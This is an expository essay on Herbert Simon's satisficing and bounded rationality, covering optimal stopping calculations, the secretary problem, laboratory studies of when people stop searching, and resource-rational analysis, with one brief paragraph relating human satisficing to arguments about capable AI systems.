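# Bounded rationality and satisficing in capable human decision-makers

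## What it means to settle for good enough

Satisficing means searching until an option meets a standard set beforehand, then taking it without looking for the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Buyers come one after another, and the seller must answer each before the next appears. If the third buyer offers $16,000, the seller accepts, even though a tenth buyer might have paid $25,000.

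The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level, the standard that separates a satisfactory outcome from an unsatisfactory one. Maximizing means choosing the most valuable option available. To maximize, the seller would need to have every offer at once, or to predict later offers well enough to make up for not having them. Bounded rationality is the broader idea of reasonable choice by an agent with limited knowledge, time and computing power. Satisficing is one form of it. Others include replacing a vague goal with a smaller one that the decision-maker can measure.

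Simon expected readers to object that any rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, so sorting prices into only satisfactory and unsatisfactory misdescribes what she wants. He replied that she often cannot choose between the two prices, because she must accept or refuse the lower one before she hears the higher. Even when she can choose, extra money above some point may be worth so little to her that she loses little by treating all higher prices as equal. Some choices also have no single "highest value". Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige may have no common unit for the four, but can still set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all.

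### Where the ideas came from

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced his thinking to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly, and the heads of the two agencies disagreed continually over how to split money between physical maintenance and play supervision. One saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place for children to play together with adult guidance. Simon had learned from his economics books that they should shift money until the last dollar brought the same return in either use. They did not, and he concluded that they could not, because nobody had a measure of what a dollar of maintenance or supervision produced. More intelligent managers would have had the same problem without that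 information.

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon contrasted real administrators with the chooser of economic theory, who knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, is certain how he will value them, and can compare them all on one scale. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, dates the concept of satisficing to that book. By Simon's account, though, he was then still describing bounded rationality mostly in negative terms, as whatever fell short of omniscience.

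Simon then described a mechanism in two papers. In the first, published in 1955, he combined search with the aspiration level, an idea he took from Kurt Lewin and other psychologists, who had found that people's standards rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. In the second, published in 1956, he showed how an organism with very little brainpower could survive by satisficing, provided its strategy suited its environment. The word "satisficing" appeared only in the second paper, according to Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs's *Satisficing* (2022). The term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

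Simon later used "satisficing" more loosely. By the 1970s, he also applied it to a planner who simplified a factory's production problem until the exact optimum could be computed, then used that answer in the more complicated real factory. The narrow sense, in which someone searches and stops at the first option that meets a standard, is more useful for judging a decision because the end of the search is a definite event to ask about.

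*From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) distinguishes two meanings of rational behaviour. A choice is substantively rational if it is right for the chooser's goal under the conditions she faces, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Simon illustrates the first with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies set amounts of protein, vitamins and minerals. Once the prices and contents of the foods are fixed, there is one right answer, and it doesn't depend on who or what solves the problem. He illustrates the second with the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route through a list of cities. Checking every possible route would find it, but the number of routes grows so fast with the number of cities that this soon becomes hopeless. The salesman then needs a method for finding a good route with an acceptable amount of work,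 because being told to take the shortest one doesn't help him.

A decision can have one of the two kinds of rationality without the other. A gambler may hit on the right answer by a foolish method, and a careful doctor may reach a wrong diagnosis. A better offer that arrives the week after a house is sold proves that the seller missed the best outcome, but it is weak evidence about whether her rule for accepting offers was sensible.

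### Mind and environment

Simon thought that judging a method of choosing requires looking at the task as well as the chooser. In 1990 he compared human rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's computing abilities as the other. In *Bounding rationality to the world*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) take the image to mean that a strategy is rational or irrational only with respect to a particular environment. A good fit between a simple rule and its setting is called ecological rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with birds. Where insects are plentiful on plants and few are in the air, a bird that picks its food off leaves will eat better than one that catches insects in flight, but in other places the advantage may reverse.

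In chess, satisficing depends on both the player's abilities and the structure of the game. In the 1955 paper, Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. When he searched two such positions only for a line of play that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each. This method requires a player who can recognize a won position on sight, and it would fail in a game where few of the winning positions looked like wins.

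The boundary between the environment and a decision-maker's own abilities is less clear than Simon's image of two scissor blades suggests. Simon noted that a person's own limits, such as top running speed or capacity for calculation, constrain a decision in the same way as outside facts, and he was willing to count them as part of the "environment" even though they are inside the body. An executive who says that circumstances forced her to stop looking for a better option may therefore be describing the market or her own tiredness.

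### Risk and uncertainty

Much also depends on what the chooser knows. Under risk, she knows the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, a bet on a fair coin that pays €20 for heads and loses €10 for tails has an average value of €5 a toss, which she can compare with the value of any other bet. Under uncertainty, she lacks some of this knowledge. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of expected utility, gave the example of planning a picnic, where things can happen that nobody could have listed beforehand. He thought people should not apply the theory to such cases.

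Artinger and colleagues reserve the word "uncertainty" for problems like the picnic. When all the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, they call the problem ambiguity. In the broader usage, uncertainty covers both. They put chess in a separate class because its rules are fully known, but it allows some 10<sup>120</sup> different games, too many for any person or machine to go through. Such problems are intractable, and in practice they leave a player in much the same position as uncertainty does, because she cannot calculate the best move and has to find a good one some other way.

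If the house seller knows how likely each price is on each coming day, she faces risk and can calculate the acceptance price that brings the highest expected sale, as Simon showed in an appendix. If she doesn't know, she faces uncertainty, and her $15,000 is a guess that she corrects as offers come in. Artinger and colleagues conclude from their review that satisficing typically does worse than optimization under risk but can beat far more complex strategies under uncertainty. They also describe an important exception under risk. When options arrive one at a time, or searching takes money or effort, the optimal policy is often to take the first option above a certain threshold, so a satisficer who happens to have the right threshold does just as well as an optimizer.

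### Two explanations for stopping

One explanation for why an able person settles for good enough is that she could not search further. On this account, good enough is second best, and she accepts it because she has run out of memory, attention, calculating power or time. Simon wrote in 1957 of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this remark with his early view that such methods are poor approximations of full rationality.

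The other explanation is that further search would not have been worthwhile, or would have made the choice worse. The economist George Stigler developed the first version in 1961 using the example of a used-car buyer, who stops searching when looking at one more car would take more in money and lost opportunities than it would bring. Todd and Gigerenzer defend the second, stronger version, arguing that in some settings people judge more accurately with less information and less processing, so extra search could do harm even if they gave up nothing to do it.

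Simon resisted Stigler's account because a buyer who weighs the cost of another look against its benefit must estimate both, in a situation that was already too complicated for him. Todd and Gigerenzer similarly object that the supposedly modest buyer must now foresee what he would find if he kept looking. This is a strong objection to the idea that buyers make this calculation, but it does not show that they stop in the wrong place. In his Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that aspiration levels that adjust to experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimal search that accounts for search costs. A dealer who has sold hundreds of houses may set a very good acceptance price without knowing why it is good.

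Both explanations can apply to the same decision. Suppose the seller cannot forecast offers and is also paying a mortgage on an empty house while she waits. She could not have identified the best buyer, and she would have been unwise to hold out for him. Simon connected the two explanations in 1955, writing that simple models of choice are useful because people's knowledge and abilities are limited. But he also insisted that how to behave sensibly within one's limits is a different question from how much better one could do if those limits were wider.

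The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the decision-maker's limits are loosened. Suppose the seller could think faster and had no deadline. If only her limits made her stop at $16,000, she will now hold out for more. If the mortgage made her stop, she will sell at about the same point as before, since thinking faster does not make waiting cheaper. If looking further tends to mislead her, being able to do so gives her no reason to. The result is harder to interpret when searching mainly takes mental effort. Greater ability reduces that effort, so even someone who stopped at exactly the right moment will search longer once she becomes more able, and her longer search does not prove that stopping earlier was a mistake.

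Simon expected added computing power to change rather little. In 1976 he wrote that computers enlarge "a little bit" the range of problems that people can handle by calculation, and that every Class A chess player, a strong amateur, played far better than any existing program. Programs now beat every human player, but from most positions they still stop searching well short of the end of the game, as people do, and play a move that has not been proven best.

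Which explanation is right matters to arguments about artificial intelligence that use capable humans as evidence. One common fear is that a very capable AI system would pursue its goal to the extreme, sacrificing everything its designers had left out of that goal. Some people reply that experts, commanders and executives are highly capable and still settle for good enough, so capability alone does not lead to maximizing. If capable humans stop searching because they run out of memory or time, this comparison is not very reassuring, since a system with far more of both could keep going. If they stop because more searching takes more effort than it is worth or leads them astray, then an AI system that faces the same tradeoff and the same gaps in knowledge has the same reasons to stop, however capable it is.

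## Working out the best point to stop searching

Judging whether someone stopped searching too early or too late requires knowing the best point to stop. For a few simple kinds of search, that point can be calculated exactly. Real searches are rarely that simple, but the calculations show what the best stopping point depends on, and experimenters have compared the calculated stopping points with what people do.

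### Simon's model step by step

In his 1955 paper, Simon started from the chooser of economic theory, though he allowed that she may consider only some of the options open to her. If she knows the probability of each outcome, she can choose the option with the highest average value. If she doesn't, she can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Either way, she must foresee every outcome and put a value on it, and Simon saw no evidence that people do this in decisions of any complexity.

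His main simplification, as in the house sale, was to count every outcome as either satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0). The chooser first picks out a set of outcomes that would satisfy her, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. Suppose a factory manager needs parts by Friday. One supplier always delivers on Wednesday or Thursday, while another usually delivers on Tuesday but is occasionally a week late. Under this rule, the manager chooses the first supplier and doesn't need to know how often the second is late. The rule is also so strict that if every supplier is occasionally late, none of them passes, even if one misses the deadline only once in a thousand orders.

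Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves this way. White picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then goes through Black's possible replies. If one of them spoils the win, White tries another move. White never has to rank the good moves against each other, which kept the search short in Simon's two test positions.

If a chooser, like the person comparing jobs, has several goals that she cannot combine into one score, an outcome is satisfactory only if it reaches the minimum for every goal. Simon applied the same idea to groups, where each member has a minimum and the group looks for something that everyone can accept. However, separate minimums rule out trade-offs, so a job that pays slightly less than the minimum fails no matter how good the rest of it is.

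These rules don't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. If there are several, the chooser takes the first one she examines, so her choice depends on the order of her search. If she finds none, she can lower her standards or look for options she had not considered. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, observe that the distinction between the options people have and the options they consider, though it looks innocuous, has since inspired its own field of research.

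### Selling a house in three days

The model describes what a seller does once she has an acceptance price, but not what that price should be. In an appendix, Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect to get if she refuses that day's offers and sets her acceptance prices as well as possible from then on. If there is a last day on which she will sell at any price, she can start the calculation there and work backwards.

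Suppose that one buyer comes each day for three days, that each offer is equally likely to be any price between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must sell on the third day if she hasn't already.

1. On day three, she takes whatever the buyer offers, which is $15,000 on average.
2. On day two, she should therefore accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers are that high, and they average $17,500. If she refuses, she can expect $15,000 the next day. Before she hears the second offer, her expected price is halfway between the two, or $16,250.
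3. On day one, she should therefore accept anything above $16,250. The chance of such an offer is 37.5%, and offers in that range average $18,125. Her expected price at the start is 0.375 × $18,125 + 0.625 × $16,250, or about $16,953.

If she could keep all three offers open and then choose the highest, she would get $17,500 on average. If she took the first offer, she would average $15,000. Using the two thresholds gains her almost four-fifths of that $2,500 difference, and she could not do better on average unless she could go back to earlier buyers.

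The best threshold falls as the deadline approaches, because fewer chances remain. The first day's threshold depends on how many days the seller has. With ten days instead of three, she should hold out on the first day for about $18,500. A seller who lowers her standards over time may therefore be following the best plan, even if she seems to be losing her nerve.

She needs a lot of information to calculate the thresholds, though to use them she only has to compare each offer with a number. She must know how many buyers will come and how likely each price is on every remaining day, which Simon called "virtually complete information" about future offers. If she expects prices between $10,000 and $20,000 but the true range is $8,000 to $18,000, her thresholds are too high, and she gets about $14,590 on average instead of the $14,950 that correct thresholds would bring.

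### Paying for each offer

In the three-day sale, she gives up only the current offer when she waits. Now suppose there is no deadline, but she must spend an amount *c*, in money or effort, to get each new offer. Let the offers be spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best possible offer.

Imagine that the seller has an offer worth *r* and is wondering whether to pay for another. The next offer helps her only if it is better than *r*. The chance of that is 1 − *r*, and the average improvement when it happens is half of 1 − *r*. Her expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − *r*)²/2. She should continue as long as this is more than *c*, and stop when it is less. The two are equal when

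*r* = 1 − √(2*c*)

The reservation value is the aspiration level that maximizes expected gain when the odds and the cost of search are known. It stays the same throughout the search because the searcher faces the same prospects after refusing each offer. If the chance that an offer is good enough is 1 − *r*, she needs 1/(1 − *r*) offers on average to find one.

| Cost per offer | Reservation value | Average number of offers | Average value accepted | Average total cost |
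|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) prove a more general version, in which the values can follow any known distribution and the chooser can go back to earlier options. The best threshold is again the value at which the expected improvement from examining one more option equals the cost of examining it. It doesn't depend on how many options there are or how many remain.

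The best rule for this problem is a satisficing rule. (Whether all satisficing is really optimizing with search costs is a separate dispute.) But the seller's threshold depends heavily on the search cost. When the cost falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, she searches ten times as long and accepts only the top 2% of offers instead of the top 20%. As the cost approaches zero, the threshold approaches the highest possible offer. A seller who can search almost for free therefore looks very much like a maximizer, although her rule has the same form as that of a seller who takes the second or third offer.

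Small mistakes in the threshold do little damage. At a cost of 0.02 per offer, the best threshold is 0.80, which leaves the seller with 0.80 on average after search costs. A threshold of 0.70 leaves her with 0.78, and one of 0.90 leaves her with 0.75. Aiming too high does more harm here than aiming too low by the same amount, because she pays for ten offers on average instead of three or four. If she is unsure of the best threshold, she has some reason to choose a lower one.

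### The secretary problem

In another famous puzzle, the chooser knows nothing about how good the options are likely to be. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version of this "secretary problem". An employer interviews a known number of candidates, one at a time and in random order. After each interview, she knows only how the candidate ranks against the earlier ones. She must hire or reject the candidate immediately, and she cannot call back anyone she has rejected. She succeeds only if she hires the best candidate of all.

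Her best strategy is to interview roughly the first 37% of the candidates without hiring any of them, then hire the next one who is better than everyone so far. With three candidates, for example, she should reject the first and hire the next one who is better. She would then hire the best candidate in three of the six possible orders, compared with two if she always hired the first.

The 37% figure comes from balancing two risks. If the employer skips too few candidates, her standard will be low, and she will probably hire someone before the best candidate arrives. If she skips too many, the best candidate will probably be among them. Suppose she skips a fraction *x* of a long list, and the best candidate comes later, at a fraction *t* of the way through. She will still be searching then only if the best of the earlier candidates was in the group she skipped, which has probability *x*/*t*.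 Adding up over all the positions from *x* to the end gives her total chance of success, −*x* ln *x*. This is highest when *x* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37, and the chance of success is then also about 0.37.

Even with the best strategy, she fails to hire the best candidate 63% of the time. In 37% of all searches, the best candidate is among those she skips, so nobody later is good enough and she ends up with the last person on the list. In the other 26%, she hires someone who is better than everyone she skipped but not the best of all. An observer who saw only the result would often think she had stopped too early or too late. Her goal is purely to maximize, yet her best strategy is to set a standard from experience and take the first candidate who exceeds it.

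However, this strategy suits an unusual employer, one who gains nothing from hiring the second-best candidate. It also assumes that she can learn only how the candidates rank against each other. If she knows how quality varies among candidates, one far above the usual standard is worth hiring even at the first interview, and the best strategy uses thresholds more like the house seller's.

### When people stop

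Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, tested people on the version in which they see only ranks. Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, summarize this experiment and an earlier one as showing that people generally use a strategy like the optimal one but start accepting candidates before seeing 37% of them. People also stopped too early in two experiments described in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs*, where they earned more for a better candidate even if it was not the best, so the all-or-nothing reward is not the only reason they stop early.

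Baumann and colleagues then ran a test closer to ordinary shopping. They asked 129 people to buy a plane ticket 200 times each. In every round, participants saw up to ten prices, one after another, drawn from a distribution with an average of $180 and a standard deviation of $20. They had to accept or refuse each price immediately, and anyone who reached the tenth ticket had to take it. Participants had studied a sample of prices beforehand, so they knew roughly what to expect. The cheapest ticket in a round earned 20 points, the most expensive earned none, and the rest earned points in proportion.

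The backward calculation from the house sale works here too, except that the player wants a low price instead of a high one. On the ninth ticket, she should accept anything below $180, because the last ticket costs $180 on average. On the eighth, she should accept anything below about $172, and on the first, anything below about $156. The best threshold rises slowly at first and steeply near the end.

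The players' thresholds rose too, but in a straight line. As a result, they accepted early tickets that they should have refused, and from about the seventh ticket onwards they refused tickets that they should have accepted. At the ninth ticket, they accepted only 28% of the time, while an optimal player would have accepted half of the time. On average, they stopped at ticket 4.7, while an optimal player would have stopped at 5.2. They earned 17.1 points a round, about 6% less than an optimal player.

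That 6% covers all of their mistakes, including searching too long, so stopping early cost them even less. This may help explain why the players did not improve over 200 rounds, even though they learned after each one how much they could have saved. When a poor threshold costs so little, its effect is hard to tell from bad luck. Stronger incentives do not necessarily help either. In *The effect of incentive structure on search in the secretary problem*, Hsiao and Kemp (2020) found that people paid a commission in proportion to the offer they accepted did no better than people paid a flat fee.

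The straight-line rule also caused predictable errors when Baumann and colleagues changed the market. In a second experiment, cheap tickets were common for some players and rare for others. An optimal player would search longer when cheap tickets are common, but people did the reverse. They stopped too early when cheap tickets were common and searched too long when they were rare, and they lost the most when they were rare. A third experiment used 60 ordinary products with prices based on Amazon's. The 95 players saw each product's average price but had no training, and they again accepted too readily at first and too reluctantly near the end.

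People can also search too much when searching costs money. Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues (2001), in *Consumer Search*, asked 97 business students in Hong Kong to find the best flat on a list. The students saw only how each flat ranked against those they had already visited. They could try to go back to an earlier flat, but it was less likely to be available the longer they had waited. Most students searched too little when visits were free, and most searched too much when each visit cost money. They also responded to patterns in the order of good and bad flats, which a rational searcher would have ignored. A simple preference for finishing early cannot explain both results, because it would have made the students stop too soon in the paid searches too.

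Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found that people searched too little. Zwick and colleagues suggest that simple rules come close to the best result in many of these tasks because profits hardly change when the threshold is slightly wrong. They are more doubtful about field studies of shoppers, because a researcher who watches someone buy a car doesn't know what another visit to a dealer would have cost the buyer or what prices the buyer expected to find. If the researcher is wrong about either, a sensible search can look too short.

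Some people do learn to stop in nearly the right place. Goldstein and colleagues put a version of the secretary problem online as a game, and 6,537 people played it 48,336 times. Each game had either 7 or 15 boxes containing different amounts of money. Players opened boxes and won only by stopping at the largest amount. They didn't know beforehand what amounts to expect, but the amounts came from the same distribution every time a person played, so players could learn which amounts were good. After a few games, their thresholds for stopping were close to the best ones.

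In the earlier studies where people failed to learn, they were either told the distribution at the start or had no way to learn it. Goldstein and colleagues compare their players to a manager who has little idea what to expect the first time she hires someone but has seen hundreds of candidates by the fiftieth. Their players improved by learning about the options rather than by learning to calculate better with odds they already knew. The players were also unpaid and free to leave, so those who played many games may have been unusually keen.

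### Whether people really stop at a threshold

These experiments show where people stop, but someone who stops after the fifth option may have decided to look at only five. Caplin and colleagues designed a task that could distinguish a threshold from a time limit. They showed students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took time and effort. All the options stayed on the screen, and the students could change their selection as often as they liked.

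In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of the most they could have won. They missed it only 7% of the time with ten simple sums, but 65% of the time with forty complicated ones, where they gave up an average of $7.12 a round. These losses measure the distance from the best option on the list and leave out the effort of doing more sums, so they can't be compared with the 6% in the ticket experiment. A student who followed the best possible stopping rule would also have missed the best option in many rounds.

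To see how the search unfolded, Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 students. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes and paid the student for whatever option she had selected at that moment. She didn't learn which moment until the round was over, so she had an incentive to keep her selection on the best option she had found so far. Each change of selection therefore recorded a provisional choice.

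For 68 of the 76 students, the changes fitted a search through the options one at a time, in which they switched when a new option was worth more than the one they held. They also tended to keep searching while they held an option below a certain value and to stop once they held one above it. A single threshold for each type of list correctly described about 86% of their decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated. Random stopping would have matched it half the time. A fixed time limit did not fit the results, because students who found a valuable option on their first selection stopped quickly, while those who changed their minds most often took much longer.

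The students' thresholds were only partly optimal. They were lower for complicated sums, as they should be when each check takes more effort. But they also rose with the length of the list, when the optimal threshold would have stayed the same. In the untimed version with simple sums, the estimated threshold was $10.05 for ten options and $16.38 for forty. For both to be optimal, students would have to value the effort of checking a sum at about 32 cents on the short list but only 7 cents on the long one, although the sums were equally hard. Students may have set higher thresholds for longer lists because they expected more from them, since the best option was worth about $12 on average among ten and $17 among forty.

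As the two minutes passed, further search became less and less likely to affect the random payment, so an optimal searcher would have lowered her threshold during the round. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this. They concluded that the students may have been satisficing for Simon's original reason, using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings instead of working out the best rule for each.

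## Telling a cognitive limit from a sound strategy

A manager has 200 applications for one job. She reads them in order, likes the twelfth, and hires that person without opening the rest. An observer who knows only this can't tell whether she ran out of time and concentration or whether reading on would have been a waste of effort. Four tests can help, each comparing what she did with what she, or someone like her, would do under other conditions. The observer therefore needs an experiment or a record of many similar decisions.

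### Four tests

| What the observer does | What he should see if a limit stopped her | What he should see if she had a sound strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the time, the stakes or the cost of search | Higher stakes make little difference, because she is already reading as much as she can | She reads more for an important post, and less when each application takes longer |
| Compares more and less able managers | Abler managers read further | They stop at about the same point, provided that searching costs them all the same |
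| Has someone read all 200 applications | The full reading often finds people who are better by more than the reading costs | The full reading finds nobody better, or too little improvement to pay for the time |
| Calculates the best stopping point for someone with her reading speed and memory | She stops where her capacity gives out, whether or not that is the best point | She stops near the calculated point |

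Changing the conditions can mislead because a deadline is itself a limit. If the manager reads more once the deadline moves, she may have been unable to read enough before, or she may have been sensibly fitting her search to the time she had. If she doesn't adjust, that doesn't prove a limit either, since using one rule for every vacancy saves her working out a new one each time. The direction of any adjustment also matters. The ticket buyers studied by Baumann and colleagues responded to the market, but in the wrong direction.

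Ability is hard to separate from the time and effort of searching, since a manager who reads applications quickly should read more of them than one who reads slowly. Experience can instead shorten the search, because a manager who knows which applications to open first may find a strong candidate sooner and stop there without making a worse choice.

If a full reading turns up a better candidate at number 150, that may be a fluke, so the observer has to average over many vacancies. He must also subtract any losses from the extra reading, including good candidates who take other jobs in the meantime. Even if the extra reading proves worthless, he has learned only that stopping did no harm, because an exhausted manager may stop at a good point by luck. The comparison holds only for the setting where he made it, since more reading may help when applications are honest but hurt when applicants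 pad them.

The calculated stopping point comes closest to answering the question, but it is the hardest to obtain because the observer needs a figure for how burdensome the manager finds the effort, which he can't measure directly. He also takes her reading speed and memory as given. If she stops at the calculated point, she has used them well, but she might have read twice as far with a better memory.

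He learns more by combining the tests. If managers stop at about the same point whatever the stakes, those with better memories read further, and the rest of the pile regularly contains people worth far more than the extra hours of reading, a cognitive limit is the likely explanation. If managers read more for senior posts and reading the whole pile is rarely worth the time, they probably have a good strategy, even if none of them could explain it.

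### Satisficing as optimizing with search costs

Some economists think the contrast between satisficing and maximizing disappears once search costs are counted. In 1964, William Baumol and Richard Quandt applied Stigler's reasoning about the used-car buyer to calculation. They argued that a firm should refine a decision only until the cost of refining it further equals the expected gain, and they called the result an "optimally imperfect" decision. On this view, the manager who hires the twelfth candidate is maximizing, because she gets the most value after subtracting the cost of finding candidates.

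The philosopher Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, replies that this confuses two stopping rules. A satisficer and an optimizer who counts search costs may stop at the same option but need different information to do so. The satisficer has to know only how good her option is and what her standard is, whereas the optimizer has to estimate the odds of finding something better, how much better it would be, and the search costs.

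Optimizers and satisficers respond differently when the odds change. Suppose the manager finds the twelfth application satisfactory, then learns that the other 188 came through a recruiter who usually sends much stronger candidates. An optimizer would read on, while a satisficer who sticks to her standard would hire the twelfth applicant. But real satisficers sometimes revise their standards. Schmidtz describes a house-hunter who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes, concludes that he had been too pessimistic, and raises his standard. The more readily people do this, the more their behaviour resembles optimizing.

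Schmidtz suspects that satisficing makes most sense for people who know exactly what they want. He mentions an acquaintance who listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to take the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%, and he bought it. Someone with only a vague idea of what she wants does better to set a time limit and then take the option she likes best of those she has seen.

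### The cost of deciding how long to think

If thinking is costly, then so is working out how long to think. The economists Sidney Winter and John Conlisk both raised this objection to the idea that satisficing is optimization with costs. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year:

1. At first, her options are simply amounts of money.
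2. But deliberating takes effort, so she must also choose a method of deliberating, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast.
3. Choosing a method takes effort as well, so she needs a way to choose among methods.
4. That choice raises the same problem, and so on without end.

If she had to solve each problem before the one below it, she would never save anything. The economist Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that, in theory, such a series can reach a point where adding another level changes nothing, and the best choice there determines everything below it. Reaching that point usually takes an uncountably infinite number of steps. Thorstad doubts that any person with a limited mind faces a problem like that, because each level takes much more effort to solve than the last and the benefits soon dwindle.

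Savage noticed a related difficulty in expected utility theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

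Simon objected to Stigler that people don't know the costs and benefits of searching further. This objection doesn't apply to Simon's own account. In a footnote to his 1955 paper, he observed that someone who looks only for a satisfactory outcome doesn't need an explicit estimate of what more information would cost. This avoids the regress, but it doesn't explain how that person arrives at a good standard for what is satisfactory.

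The regress, like Simon's objection, counts against the idea that people calculate when to stop, but much less against the weaker claim that they stop at about the right point.

### Resource rationality

Psychologists have built a research programme on the weaker claim. Resource rationality is the best use of limited computation, counting the cost of thinking. It applies to heuristics, which are simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information, as well as to more elaborate methods. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best method for a person in a given situation as the one that maximizes

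(expected value of the result) − (expected cost of the time and mental effort used)

among all the methods that her brain can carry out. Time and effort are costly because she could have spent them on other decisions.

Lieder and Griffiths point out two differences between their account and Stigler's. Stigler counted the cost of collecting information, such as visiting shops to learn their prices. They also count the effort of thinking about that information, which is greater for a buyer who imagines every use she might have for a product than for one who only compares prices. Stigler left the buyer to work out for herself how long to search. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have usually solved that problem for her, so she only has to follow a simple rule.

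That is how they avoid the regress, but evolution and learning are imperfect too, and a person's experience may not have prepared her for the situation she is in. Lieder and Griffiths therefore don't expect people's rules to be perfect. They also relax the definition of the best method to mean the best one given what experience and evolution have taught the person about the world. A manager who follows such a rule in an industry that has just changed may be resource-rational and still stop searching at a bad point.

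To apply the approach, researchers describe the problem, make assumptions about which mental operations people can perform and how much time or effort each takes, and work out the best procedure. They then compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two differ. Satisficing can be the best procedure when getting information takes money, time or effort, as it was for the house seller who paid for each offer.

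People sometimes do worse than the best strategy. In one common experiment, participants watch moving dots, judge whether more of them are going left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a participant should collect before answering, and people collect more than that. They decide too slowly, whereas psychologists have often concluded that people think too little and decide too fast.

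### One sample or many

In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) worked out how much thinking a simple choice is worth. Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. She can't calculate the odds exactly, but she can imagine one way the traffic might be today and see which route would be faster. Each imagined case is a sample from her beliefs, and she can draw as many as she likes before choosing the route that was faster in most of them.

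Suppose her beliefs give the bridge a probability of 0.7 of being faster, and that this is accurate. With unlimited samples, she would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. With one sample, she takes the bridge 70% of the time and the tunnel 30% of the time, so her chance of being right is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

With three samples, the majority favours the bridge 78.4% of the time, and her chance of being right is

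0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 ≈ 0.61

If she chose at random, she would be right half the time. One sample therefore gains her eight percentage points, and two more gain her about three. (Adding only a second sample gains nothing, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie.)

Whether the extra accuracy is worth having depends on how long a sample takes. Imagine a worker who makes choices like this all day, earning $1 for each correct choice and nothing for a mistake. Each sample takes her one second. The table shows her average hourly earnings when carrying out a choice takes 1, 10 or 40 seconds.

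| Samples per choice | Correct | 1 second to act | 10 seconds to act | 40 seconds to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $1,800 | $180 | $45.00 |
| 1 | 58% | $1,044 | $190 | $50.93 |
| 3 | 61% | $552 | $170 | $51.37 |
| 5 | 63% | $381 | $152 | $50.78 |

When acting is as quick as sampling, she earns most by guessing. When acting takes 10 seconds, she should draw one sample, and when it takes 40 seconds, she should draw three. The best number keeps growing as sampling gets faster relative to acting, and if samples took no time, she should never stop drawing them.

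The last column also separates the cost of a cognitive limit from the cost of a poor strategy. If the worker could think instantly, she would be right 70% of the time and earn $63 an hour. Because each sample takes a second, the most she can earn with a fixed number of samples is $51.37. She loses the other $11.63 because she thinks slowly, and no change of strategy would recover it. If she guesses, she earns $45 and loses another $6.37 to poor strategy. An observer who compared her only with an instant thinker would blame her strategy for the whole $18.

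The worker's odds are always 70 to 30, whereas Vul and colleagues averaged over choices that ranged from toss-ups to near certainties. They found that a single sample is best when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains and acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. They also tried more flexible rules that let the chooser stop early if the first few samples agree. Choosers following these rules took about as many samples on average and gained only slightly more.

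Some evidence suggests that people decide from very few samples. In one earlier experiment, people learned to sort objects into two categories. Their average answers were close to those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. But when Goodman and other colleagues examined the answers of more than 100 individuals, each person seemed to have used only one or a few of the rules. This is consistent with deciding from a small sample, but it doesn't show that the sample was the right size, because the researchers didn't measure how long these people took to think of another rule.

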